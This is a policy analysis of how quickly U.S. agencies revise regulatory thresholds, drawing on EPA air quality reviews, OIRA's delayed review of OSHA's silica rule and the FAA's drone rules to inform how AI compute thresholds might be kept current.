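An agency would have to raise a compute threshold tenfold about every 18 months to keep it equally far behind the frontier. If each amendment took two and a half years, the agency would have to start the next one well before finishing the last.

### Catching too many models and missing others

A rule that covers too many models imposes audits and reports on developers whose systems pose no unusual danger. It also spreads the regulator's staff over hundreds of models when a few deserve most of their attention.

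It is harder to notice when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because developers below it don't have to report. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. By October 2026, three years after the executive order, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold. Developers can also avoid a large training run through methods such as distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a large one and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado warns that models with identical capabilities may then fall under different rules.

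California's legislators worried about both problems while drafting SB 1047. Bullock and colleagues recount that the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one that used 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have included newer, more efficient models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with the $100 million cost floor, which would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

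Raising the compute threshold excludes ordinary models, but catching efficient ones requires lowering it. Which way an agency should move the threshold depends on its purpose. If it fears a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon, the threshold should fall over time because producing that ability takes less and less compute. If it wants early sight of models whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise with the frontier. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Bullock and colleagues describe a definition suited to the second purpose, under which models would leave the category once regulators knew them well.

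### Rules that age more slowly

An agency interested in the newest models could reduce the need for amendments by setting a relative threshold. For example, the rule could cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. In Epoch's main projection, developers release about 11 notable models above that threshold in 2030. But a company would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, and some of them don't publish it.

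Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities rather than compute, and to update it regularly. This would remove the gap between compute and capability, but capability tests also go out of date. METR announced an enlarged set of tasks on 29 January 2026 and added its warning about readings above 16 hours on 8 May, just over three months later. That is less than the legal minimum for a major rule. METR also needs at least a week or two to test each model, and it skips some important releases. A capability-based definition is also hard to use in rules about training, because nobody can generally test a model's capabilities until it exists.

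A duty to assess and report lasts longer than any of these tests. Suppose a rule requires developers to check whether each new frontier model can help with cyberattacks, using the best methods available, and to send the results to an agency. The agency would not have to amend the rule when models improve or researchers invent better methods. The rule would be less certain, though, because a company can dispute which methods are best more easily than it can dispute a count of operations.

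Such a duty still needs a criterion for whom it covers. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recommend using compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and including a way to update the threshold. If the threshold is out of date, the developer of a harmless model above it then only has to run the tests and file a report, but a dangerous model below it still escapes scrutiny. An agency could set the threshold low so that efficiency gains take longer to bring dangerous models below it, but it would then need enough staff to read the reports.

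## Air quality standards and the missed five-year reviews

A legislature that expects a threshold to go out of date can require an agency to review it on a fixed schedule. Arnold and Bernardo proposed this for frontier AI laws, and Congress has required it for air pollution limits since 1977. The EPA must review each national limit every five years, but it often finishes late, and it left its lead limit unchanged for three decades.

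These limits, called national ambient air quality standards (NAAQS), cap the outdoor concentration of six pollutants: carbon monoxide, lead, particulate matter, ozone, nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide. States must meet the limits by controlling factories, power stations and other sources. As with a compute threshold, an agency has to choose a number while the evidence about harm keeps changing.

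### The duty and the steps of a review

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Subsection (d) gave EPA until 31 December 1980 to complete "a thorough review" of the standards and the science behind them, and requires another review every five years. EPA must make whatever revisions are "appropriate", so a review can lawfully end with no change. It may also revise a standard early.

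The same subsection sets up the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, an independent group of seven that includes a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee must also review the limits every five years and recommend changes, about a year before EPA's own review is due. EPA can reject the advice but must explain why.

EPA (2024) divides a review into planning, assessment and decision. In the planning phase, EPA gathers views from scientists and the public, sometimes at a workshop, and publishes a schedule for the whole review. Its staff then bring together the relevant research in a science assessment, estimate the risks at different pollution levels, and set out the options in a policy assessment. The advisory committee comments on drafts. These documents have generally needed several versions before the scientists were satisfied, according to the Congressional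 Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*. EPA publishes a proposal only after these steps, then takes comments and issues a final rule. Most of the work therefore comes before Yackee and Yackee would start counting.

Congress once expected EPA to move much faster. In 1970 it gave the agency 30 days to propose its first standards and at most another 90 to finalize them. The carbon monoxide limits EPA set in 1971 are still in force.

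### Actual intervals

Most of the dates in the table come from *NAAQS*, a survey the law firm Jenner & Block published in April 2026. The particle limits are annual averages in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Pollutant | Earlier decision | Next decision | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978, first limit | 2008, cut tenfold | 30 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016, kept | 8 |
| Lead | 2016 | None by April 2026 | About 10 so far |
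| Ozone | 2015, revised | 2020, kept | 5 |
| Ozone | 2020 | None by April 2026 | Over 5 so far |
| Fine particles | 2012, limit of 12 | 2020, kept | 8 |
| Fine particles | 2020 | 2024, cut to 9 | Just over 3 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971, first limits | 2011, kept for the third time | 40, for three reviews |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | None by April 2026 | About 15 so far |

Only the 2020 ozone review came roughly on time. The 2024 particle decision was early because EPA chose to reopen the question. For carbon monoxide, seven deadlines passed between 1980 and 2010, and EPA had completed three reviews by 2011.

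Jenner & Block also list the reviews for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides as overdue, bringing the total to five of the six pollutants. For ozone, EPA had asked for new research in August 2023 but had not issued the plan that sets the schedule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

A late review does little harm if the old limit was about right. EPA kept its carbon monoxide limits every time it reviewed them, so those delays may not have mattered much, but the delay over lead is harder to excuse.

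### Lead, and how a deadline suit works

EPA set its first lead limit in 1978, at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and left it unchanged through six review deadlines. In 2008 it cut the limit to 0.15. EPA wrote in *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008) that the purpose was to protect public health as the Clean Air Act requires. If that required the new limit, the old one must have been too weak for some of those thirty years, though it is hard to say how many.

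EPA finished that review under a court timetable. The Clean Air Act allows private groups to sue the agency when it fails to perform a mandatory duty, such as the five-year review. If the group wins or EPA settles, a judge approves a schedule for the decision but cannot tell EPA what limit to set.

The Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued EPA over the lead standard. The Congressional Research Service describes the result as a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, dated September 2005. According to a list of documents kept by EPA, the agency had already written a work plan for the science in January 2005. It produced drafts of its main scientific document in December 2005 and May 2006, the final version in October 2006, and the staff's policy paper in November 2007. The court extended the date for a final decision twice, in April and July 2008. EPA published its proposal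 on 20 May 2008 (EPA 2008) and the final rule on 12 November.

The final rule came more than three years after the court set its schedule but 176 days after the proposal, which was fast. Counted from the January 2005 work plan, the review took less than four years, so EPA could thoroughly review a complicated pollutant within the five years Congress allowed. Most of the thirty years had passed before that review began.

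### The fine-particle standard of 2024

Fine particles, often called soot, come from vehicles, power stations, factories and wildfires, and contribute to heart attacks and asthma. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit recounts how EPA changed its position on fine particles twice in five years.

In December 2020, during President Trump's first term, EPA completed a five-year review and kept the annual limit at 12. The advisory committee had split. Some members thought the link between particles and deaths was too uncertain to justify a lower limit, while others pointed to studies that found harm in places already below 12. In June 2021, under President Biden, EPA announced that it would reconsider the limit. In May 2022 it published a supplement on important newer studies rather than redoing the whole science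 assessment. This time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10. EPA chose 9 in February 2024, about 32 months after announcing the reconsideration. AP (2026) reports that EPA estimated the new limit would prevent 4,500 premature deaths.

Twenty-five Republican-led states and several business groups challenged the rule. The court heard the case in December 2024, and two months later EPA, now under President Trump again, asked the judges to wait while it reviewed the limit. EPA first said it would write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it asked the court to strike the rule down and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant". *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes the request as part of a wider pattern in which the administration asks courts to cancel its predecessor's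 rules, which spares agencies from repealing them through notice and comment.

On 26 June 2026 the three judges unanimously refused, rejecting the argument by EPA and the challengers that an early revision needs the same "thorough review" as a scheduled one. They called the five-year review an "action-forcing device" to stop the limits falling too far behind the science, and reasoned that requiring a full review for every early change would prevent EPA from responding promptly to new findings. They added that an early revision does not excuse EPA from the next full review. On that reading, a thorough review of particles was probably also due at the end of 2025, which would mean the reviews of all six pollutants are late.

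The freedom to revise early can also help those who want looser limits. Lawyers at Bracewell (2026) point out that the current EPA could use the same shortcut to reconsider the 2024 limit. It would still need a proposal, public comments and a reasoned explanation.

The limit has had little practical effect. After setting it, EPA had two years to designate which areas met it, and missed that deadline in February 2026. Health and environmental groups sued on 13 April and asked for the designations within 150 days. A federal judge in California ruled against EPA on 17 July but gave it until 6 February 2027, according to Jones (2026), *EPA Court Deadlines For PM2.5 Designations*. The court decided the case in about three months, but its order gives EPA three years in total for a two-year task. States generally then have 18 months to submit plans for the areas that fail, which extends the process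 to August 2028.

EPA is appealing the judge's order (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). It still wrote to the states in October to begin the designations, but said it did not think the standard should be implemented. The states and business groups had asked the Supreme Court in August to review the June ruling. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, found no sign of a decision on that request by 17 November, so the limit of 9 remained in force.

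### Why the reviews run late

The scientific work is a burden because EPA has to reflect the latest knowledge about every identifiable effect of a pollutant on health and then satisfy a committee of specialists. By March 2006 the problem was familiar enough that an EPA staff group recommended changes to the process (EPA 2006). Workload could plausibly explain gaps of six or eight years, but it is a poor explanation for gaps of fifteen years for carbon monoxide and thirty for lead.

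Cost influences the timing of reviews less directly. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits, though states and regulators may consider it when they work out how to meet them. But a strict limit can determine whether a company may build or expand a plant. An official who thinks a stricter limit would be too expensive can't reject it for that reason, but can put off the review. It would be hard to prove that anyone had delayed a review because of cost.

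Some members of Congress have tried to change both the cost rule and the schedule. A 2017 bill would have replaced the five-year cycle with a ten-year one, and a House draft discussed in 2025 would also have lengthened it, according to Hill Heat's *Weakening the Clean Air Act National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2025). In *Testimony of John D. Walke* (2025), Walke opposed the 2025 proposals on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. He cited health organisations that had objected to the 2017 bill on the grounds that public protections should rest on current science. A ten-year cycle would have made the two eight-year gaps in the table lawful, but not the thirty-year gap for lead.

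Politics seems to explain the recent record best. EPA's position on fine particles has changed with each new president since 2020, and a lawsuit against the 2020 decision was still on hold in June 2026, after more than a full five-year review cycle. Presidents have also stepped in directly, as when President Obama asked EPA in 2011 to withdraw a draft ozone standard. Only outsiders enforce the review deadline, and the groups that normally sue over late reviews have stopped doing so. In April 2026, Jenner & Block found no pending suit over any of the five overdue reviews and explained that environmental groups would rather have no review than one likely to go against them.

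### Prompt or well founded

A late standard based on good evidence may be better than a prompt one based on thin evidence. The 2008 lead limit gives this argument some support, since EPA reviewed it in 2016 and kept it. The 2020 particle decision may show the risk of hurrying. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) notes that in 2018 EPA announced measures to speed up its ozone and particle reviews and at the same time disbanded an expert panel of the kind that had traditionally advised its staff. EPA finished both reviews in 2020 but reopened the particle decision within six months, though the change of president could explain that as easily as any weakness in the science.

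Critics make the same complaint about the 2024 limit. In their *Amicus Brief* for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Shapiro and Burrus call the supplement a deliberately narrow look at a few studies. The appeals court answered that reading more studies that were unlikely to affect the limit could delay the result without improving it.

The argument for patience holds only if the agency spends the extra time on evidence. EPA mostly did not do so for lead, since the review that produced the new limit took less than four of the thirty years. EPA also doesn't have to choose between patience and speed, because the Clean Air Act allows it to make a partial update when important studies appear and still do a full review every five years.

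### No default when the deadline passes

Section 109(d) sets no consequence for missing a deadline. The old limit stays in force until EPA acts, so anyone who prefers it to the likely replacement gains from delay. A lead smelter might have gained in the 1990s, when the replacement was likely to be stricter, and an environmental group gains in 2026, when it is likely to be weaker.

Congress could have made the advisory committee's recommendation take effect if EPA missed the deadline. An administration that disliked the recommendation would then have had a strong reason to finish its review. But this would have given considerable power to seven appointed experts, and it would have produced no number in 2020, when the committee could not agree. Congress could instead have made each limit tighten automatically by a fixed percentage. If EPA was right to keep its carbon monoxide limits, it would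 then have had to reverse the automatic change three times.

A review duty for AI, such as the yearly reassessment in California's frontier AI law, raises the same question of what happens if nobody acts on it. Five years would be far too long between reviews of a compute threshold, because at the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI projects, the largest training runs would grow about 2,000-fold in that time. A default for missed reviews is easier to write for compute than for lead, because a legislature could make the threshold rise by a set factor each year unless the agency decided otherwise. An automatic increase would suit a law meant to follow the frontier, but not one aimed at a fixed level of danger.

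## White House review and the silica dust rule

The White House more often influences rules through OIRA than through personal requests like President Obama's over ozone. OIRA reviews a significant rule twice, and each review typically takes two or three months. But when OSHA, the workplace safety agency, submitted a proposed limit on silica dust in February 2011, OIRA took two and a half years to review it.

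### How OIRA reviews a rule

Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 1980 to control government paperwork, and President Reagan gave it power over the content of rules by executive order the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Executive Order 12866 replaced Reagan's order in 1993 and still governs the review process.

Each agency gives OIRA a list of the rules it plans and marks those it considers significant. OIRA makes the final decision on which rules it reviews. It has ten working days to add other rules to those the agency marked, and it may waive review of any the agency marked.

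The agency then submits the draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, written by OIRA's acting head (Clark, 2025), describes the next steps. An OIRA official circulates the draft to other affected agencies, White House policy councils and legal offices. They check that it complies with the law, fits the President's priorities and rests on coherent analysis. The agency answers their comments and may change the draft. OIRA can also return a draft for more work, with a letter explaining why.

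OIRA has 90 days to finish its review, plus any extension. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an industry-aligned group, reads the budget director's approval and the agency head's request as two conditions for a single extension, which would limit a review to 120 days. If each is instead a separate way to extend the review, the executive order doesn't prevent OIRA from suggesting that the agency head request an open-ended extension.

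Once the time limit passes, the order allows the agency to publish the rule unless OIRA has returned it. But an agency head who did so would be defying the White House, and the President can usually dismiss the heads of executive agencies. Clark's guidance omits this option and instructs agencies to publish only after OIRA concludes its review. An agency head can also take a dispute to the President, but outsiders can't. The order doesn't give anyone a right to sue over a late review, whereas environmental groups can sue the EPA when it misses an air quality deadline.

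### Review times and what they leave out

*Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (Copeland 2013), written for ACUS, the federal advisory body on procedure, is the main study of delay at OIRA. Reviews averaged about 50 days from 1994 to 2011, and no year's average exceeded 62. The average then rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. The number of reviews that ran past 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

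Obama was running for re-election in 2012, and Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) reports the view of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) that the slowdown may have been politically motivated. However, the 140-day average probably overstates how long a new review took in 2013, because OIRA was clearing old cases, which raises the average. Nearly two dozen of the reviews it completed that year had taken more than a year (ACUS, 2013).

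Copeland also interviewed senior officials at 11 agencies, who spoke anonymously. They described informal reviews that often lasted many months, or even years, before the agency formally submitted its draft. The official count starts only at submission, so if OIRA staff discuss a draft for ten months and then formally review it for 60 days, the recorded review time is 60 days. A falling average review time may therefore mean that OIRA is working faster, or that it is doing more of the work before submission.

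Clark encourages early contact because an agency that settles disagreements beforehand has a better chance of finishing review within 90 days, so early contact isn't always a way to hide delay. But nobody outside the government can tell how much time it takes.

*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) puts the typical review in recent years at roughly two and a half months, about 50% longer than the average before 2012. Crews works for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, and uses the government's database. OIRA reviewed 449 rules in 2025, 98 of them economically significant.

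### Silica dust, from 1971 to 2016

Workers breathe silica dust when they cut, grind or drill stone, concrete and brick. The dust can cause lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable lung disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018) traces OSHA's original limits, adopted in 1971, to a 1929 study of granite cutters in Vermont. For quartz, the most common form of silica, these limits allowed about 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air in general industry and about 250 in construction. In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms. OSHA asked for public comments on the recommendation that year but did not propose a rule.

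OSHA revised nearly all its exposure limits together in 1989. For silica in general industry, it only converted the old formula into modern units, which gave a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic meter. In 1992 it proposed lowering the construction limit to the same level, but a federal appeals court struck down the 1989 revisions that year, which also ended the new proposal.

OSHA's next attempt began in earnest in 1997, according to the Center for Effective Government's *More American Workers Will Die as Silica Rule Delayed*. Public Citizen counts 19 years for the rule, starting at about the same time. Work stalled between 2004 and 2008, and President Obama's appointees revived it in 2009. Before proposing the rule, OSHA had to hold a small-business review panel because it expected the rule to have a significant effect on many small firms.

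OSHA sent the draft to OIRA on 14 February 2011. The review lasted 921 days, about ten times the 90-day limit (Safety+Health, *The silica effect*). OSHA released the proposal on 23 August 2013, with a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air for all the industries it covered. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had recommended the same limit in 1974 (Center for Public Integrity, 2013).

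OSHA published its proposed rule, *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, in the Federal Register on 12 September 2013. It gave the public 90 days to comment and scheduled hearings to begin in March 2014. OSHA sent the final version to OIRA for review in late 2015, when the National Law Review warned that such reviews often ran well past 90 days. This review did not exceed 90 days by much, if at all, and OSHA published the final rule on 25 March 2016. Construction firms had until September 2017 to comply, and most other employers had until June 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in December 2017.

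| Stage | Who was working on the rule | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to February 2011 | OSHA | 14 years |
| February 2011 to August 2013 | OIRA, first review | 921 days |
| August 2013 to late 2015 | OSHA | 2 years and 4 months |
| Late 2015 to March 2016 | OIRA, second review | 3 months |

OIRA's two reviews took up about 15 percent of the 19 years, but slightly more than half of the five years between the first submission and the final rule. Yackee and Yackee count from the published proposal, which would give 925 days here and leave out the first review.

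If OIRA had finished the first review in 90 days and OSHA had worked at the same pace afterwards, the rule would have appeared in December 2013. It would still have been one of the slowest on record, because OSHA had already spent 14 years on it. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 642 deaths a year, so by its figures the extra 831 days would result in nearly 1,500 deaths the rule could have prevented. Industry groups called OSHA's estimates inflated because they exceeded the number of silicosis deaths on record. OSHA replied that it had also counted deaths from other lung diseases.

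### Better analysis or unaccountable delay

Supporters of White House review argue that it improves an agency's analysis and catches conflicts with other parts of the government. A draft from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2013) cites Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, and Cass Sunstein, who was running OIRA when the silica draft arrived, among the scholars who support it. ACUS reaffirmed its own support in *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review*, but urged OIRA to keep to the time limits whenever possible and be more open about delays.

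The long silica review also had supporters. In February 2013 the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness reprinted O'Connor (2013), *Two years old, Silica Rule remains mired at OIRA*, a complaint about the delay, under the heading "OMB Continues To Do Its Job". An editor's note welcomed the scrutiny because the construction market was only starting to recover.

It is hard to see what the two and a half years of review added to the analysis. After the review, OSHA estimated that the proposed rule would cost $637 million a year. By the final rule, the estimate had risen to just over $1 billion, though some of the increase may have come from hydraulic fracturing, an industry that OSHA had identified too late for its first analysis. Construction trade groups estimated $4.9 billion. Courts have held that OSHA may not use cost-benefit analysis to set health standards, so the analysis couldn't determine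 the limit, but OSHA did need cost figures to show that industries could afford to comply.

The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, objected to OIRA's practice of meeting any group that asks. Two years into the silica review, the Center counted seven meetings with industry, one with unions and one with a medical society. According to Bloomberg BNA, the American Foundry Society argued at an OIRA meeting in March 2013 that a lower limit was unnecessary and would impose massive costs on metal casting.

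These meetings don't prove that lobbying caused the delay. The Senate confirmed a new head of OIRA, Howard Shelanski, in June 2013 (GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews*), and OSHA released the proposal two months later. That timing suggests a decision at the top mattered more than unfinished analysis, but doesn't prove it. The executive order requires OIRA to disclose its meetings with outsiders and the agency to identify the changes OIRA suggested, but it doesn't require anyone to explain why a review is late. The critics are right about accountability, although the 50-day average before 2012 shows that formal review can be fairly quick.

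### Wider review and a faster track for deregulation

Independent agencies, whose leaders Congress had tried to insulate from the President, were exempt from OIRA review until 2025. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 ended the exemption for nearly all of them, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Clark gave them until 21 April 2025 to comply. The order still exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Congress could therefore no longer keep AI thresholds out of White House review simply by having an independent commission set them.

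The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the nuclear commission's rules, put their average OIRA review at 66 days in June 2026 and 70 days by September. The September average was more than twice the commission's usual 30-day comment period. Two reviews of that length would add about 140 days to a rule that would not have needed them before 2025. OIRA had held one final rule, on alternatives to credit ratings, for 358 days.

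OIRA has meanwhile promised to work faster on deregulation. In a memo of 21 October 2025, Clark set a presumptive limit of 28 days for deregulatory actions, and 14 days for repealing rules that are unlawful on their face. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) explains that the measures cover actions that reduce regulatory burdens or rescind rules. Clark justified the measures by complaining of the "ossification of the regulatory process", the same problem McGarity described in 1992.

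The memo also encourages agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*. The National Law Review notes that the memo does not have the force of law and expects it to lead to more lawsuits. Those lawsuits may use up some of the time agencies save at OIRA.

The available figures are weak evidence of whether the shorter limits have worked. Crews's estimate for 2025 covers only about ten weeks after the memo. The nuclear commission's 70-day average is well above 28 days, but the tracker does not separate deregulatory rules from others. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, Owens credits two independent agencies with cutting regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and presents this as evidence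 for OIRA review. The figure doesn't measure speed, and the agencies might have made the same cuts without the review.

### Which AI thresholds could use the faster track

An agency that tightened an AI threshold probably couldn't use the 28-day limit, because it would be adding duties for developers. It would also be subject to Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to repeal ten regulations for every new one (Epstein Becker & Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*). An agency with only a few AI rules would have to make most of those repeals in other fields.

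Whether a change to a compute threshold qualifies for the fast track depends on its direction. Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would free some developers from their duties, so the agency could plausibly call the change deregulatory. Lowering it to catch smaller models that have become dangerous would bring in more developers. The fast track therefore suits an agency that wants the threshold to rise with the frontier, but not one that wants to keep covering models above a fixed level of danger. Replacing compute with a capability test would release some developers and cover others, and OIRA would have to decide whether the change was deregulatory overall.

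Shortening each of two reviews from 90 days to 28 would save at most 124 days. METR's time horizon has recently doubled in about that time. But the saving is small for a rule that takes years to draft, and the requirement to repeal ten regulations could easily cause more delay.

A tighter threshold could still get through review quickly if the White House wanted it. Executive Order 12866 sets no minimum time for review, and OIRA can waive review or speed it up in an emergency. Congress could also set a statutory deadline for each update. Under the order, agencies with such deadlines must leave OIRA time for its review where practicable, but the order's ban on publishing before the review ends does not override a law that requires publication. A court could enforce the deadline if someone sued.

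## Drone rules at the Federal Aviation Administration since 2012

Congress has repeatedly set deadlines for drone rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the air safety agency within the Department of Transportation, has usually missed them. The FAA has written several drone rules since 2012, so it is possible to compare each one with what operators wanted to do by the time it was issued.

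The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of February 2012 called for a plan to integrate civil drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a D.C. Circuit opinion (Garland, 2018), explains three of the act's provisions that shaped later drone regulation. Section 332 required a final rule on small drones, those under 55 pounds. Section 333 let the Department of Transportation clear some drones to fly before that rule was ready. Section 336 barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft that hobbyists fly within sight and under certain safety conditions.

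### The rules so far

The FAA proposed its small-drone rule, known as Part 107, in February 2015 and finished it in June 2016, nine months after the deadline for full integration. Part 107 lets certified pilots fly small drones for business. The original version limited flights to daylight or twilight and required pilots to keep the drone in sight, which ruled out most parcel delivery and long pipeline inspections.

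The next rule, on remote identification, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio so that their operators can be identified. The FAA proposed it in December 2019 and published the final version in January 2021. Operators had until September 2023 to comply, and the FAA then held off enforcement until March 2024 because equipment was scarce. Three months later, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), drone companies were telling federal auditors that a local radio broadcast was not enough for advanced flights, which need live data over a network.

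Part 108, the rule for flight beyond the operator's line of sight, is unfinished.

| Rule | Proposed | Final | In force | Proposal to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No proposal | December 2015 | December 2015 | None |
| Small drones (Part 107) | February 2015 | June 2016 | August 2016 | 16 months |
| Remote identification | December 2019 | January 2021 | April 2021, enforced from March 2024 | Just over 12 months |
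| Beyond line of sight (Part 108) | August 2025 | Not by 3 December 2026 | Not yet | Nearly 16 months so far |

The FAA is not especially slow at getting from a proposal to a final rule. Part 107 took 491 days, less than the 578-day average that O'Connell found for the Department of Transportation. But Congress had ordered the rule three years before the FAA proposed it, so the full wait was more than four years. The remote identification rulemaking was also quick, but more than three years then passed before anyone enforced the rule.

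### Part 108 and its deadlines

The FAA began work on Part 108 in 2021, and an advisory committee of outside experts reported in March 2022. In 2023 the FAA was aiming to publish a proposal by August 2024. An FAA safety official explained that the agency had already produced "a couple thousand pages" of regulation that year and that its rulemaking "pipeline is only so big" (Inside Unmanned Systems' *‘We Owe You a Path’ to Certification and BVLOS Flight*).

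Congress then passed the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, which gave the agency four months, until 16 September 2024, to publish a proposal, and 16 months from publication to issue the final rule. The FAA missed the September deadline. The agency's head left in January 2025, and a series of mysterious drone sightings over the north-eastern states had meanwhile alarmed the public. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to publish the proposal within 30 days, by 6 July, and the final rule within 240 days of the proposal, according to Commercial UAV News (2025).

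The FAA (2025) published its proposal on 7 August, nearly 11 months after the statute's deadline and a month after the executive order's. The order may have sped up the proposal, but so may the new head of the agency, whom the Senate had just confirmed. The FAA also missed the order's early April 2026 deadline for the final rule.

The statutory deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the rule was still at OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July. The FAA had given OIRA 150 days to finish its review before the deadline, compared with the standard 90, and OIRA had used 146 of them. If the rule is late, the White House will bear much of the blame for the last stage.

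Congress weakened its own deadline for the final rule by counting from the date the FAA published its proposal. If the FAA had published on time in September 2024, the final rule would have been due in January 2026. Because it published late, it gained almost 11 more months. A fixed calendar date for the final rule would have avoided this.

Part 108 also had unusually broad support from the drone industry, Congress and the President, yet they still waited about five years for it. An agency writing a rule that its industry opposed could expect more resistance at every stage.

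### Exemptions and waivers

While it wrote these rules, the FAA allowed some flights case by case. Before Part 107, it used section 333 to grant exemptions to thousands of commercial operators. Part 107 then let operators apply for waivers from limits such as the bans on flying at night, over people or beyond the operator's sight.

The FAA received more than 1,000 waiver applications in the first months after Part 107 took effect and granted over 300 (TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process*). By January 2020 it had issued about 3,600 waivers, more than 95 percent of them for night flights, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 107 Waivers*. When an agency keeps granting the same waiver on similar terms, it can usually write those terms into the rule. The FAA did this in January 2021, amending Part 107 to let pilots fly at night with extra training and anti-collision lights.

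Flights beyond line of sight have been harder to standardise. GAO counts just over 1,000 waivers for them by December 2025. An audit by DOT's inspector general found that approvals for such flights rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. These figures aren't comparable with GAO's because they also include flights approved through air carrier certificates and exemptions. The audit cites a forecast of more than a million approvals by 2027, which would be very hard to handle one at a time.

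The main burdens on applicants are paperwork, delay and a high risk of refusal. Anyone who wants to fly beyond line of sight must show, among other things, how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. An earlier audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), found that the FAA had turned down 73 percent of requests for operations such as flying over people or out of sight, and often explained its refusals poorly. It also found a large backlog of requests to fly in airspace used by crewed aircraft.

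The refusal rate may have risen since then. In *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, published in Inside Unmanned Systems, the head of the drone industry's trade association estimates that the FAA approved 9 percent of applications in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. The association was lobbying for Part 108 when it published these estimates. Some refusals were surely deserved, since the 2018 audit found that the FAA had trouble getting enough information from applicants.

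Waivers let an agency respond to a new use before it has a rule, and the FAA was still relying on them in late 2026. It had recently used a separate waiver power in the 2024 Act to authorise the first drone flight beyond line of sight from the US coast over the Gulf, to a Shell oil platform (RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026)). But each waiver covers only the operator who applied, and a later rule may not match what the agency has been approving. Zoldi reports in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that industry experts see a substantial gap between the flights the FAA already permits and those Part 108 would allow.

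### The registration rule and Taylor v. Huerta

The FAA moved fastest in late 2015, when it expected people to receive hundreds of thousands of drones as holiday presents. On 22 October it announced that it was reconsidering whether hobbyists had to register their aircraft. On 16 December it published an interim final rule without first taking public comment. Anyone who owned a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds had to register, pay five dollars and mark the aircraft with a number. People who did not register risked fines and up to three years in prison.

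The whole process took 55 days, slightly less than the legal minimum for even a small notice-and-comment rule. It also worked, as about 760,000 hobbyists registered (Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*).

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, sued without a lawyer. He argued that the rule violated section 336, which said that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA replied that older laws already required owners to register every aircraft, and that it had chosen not to enforce them against hobbyists. It also pointed out that the 2012 Act was meant to improve aviation safety.

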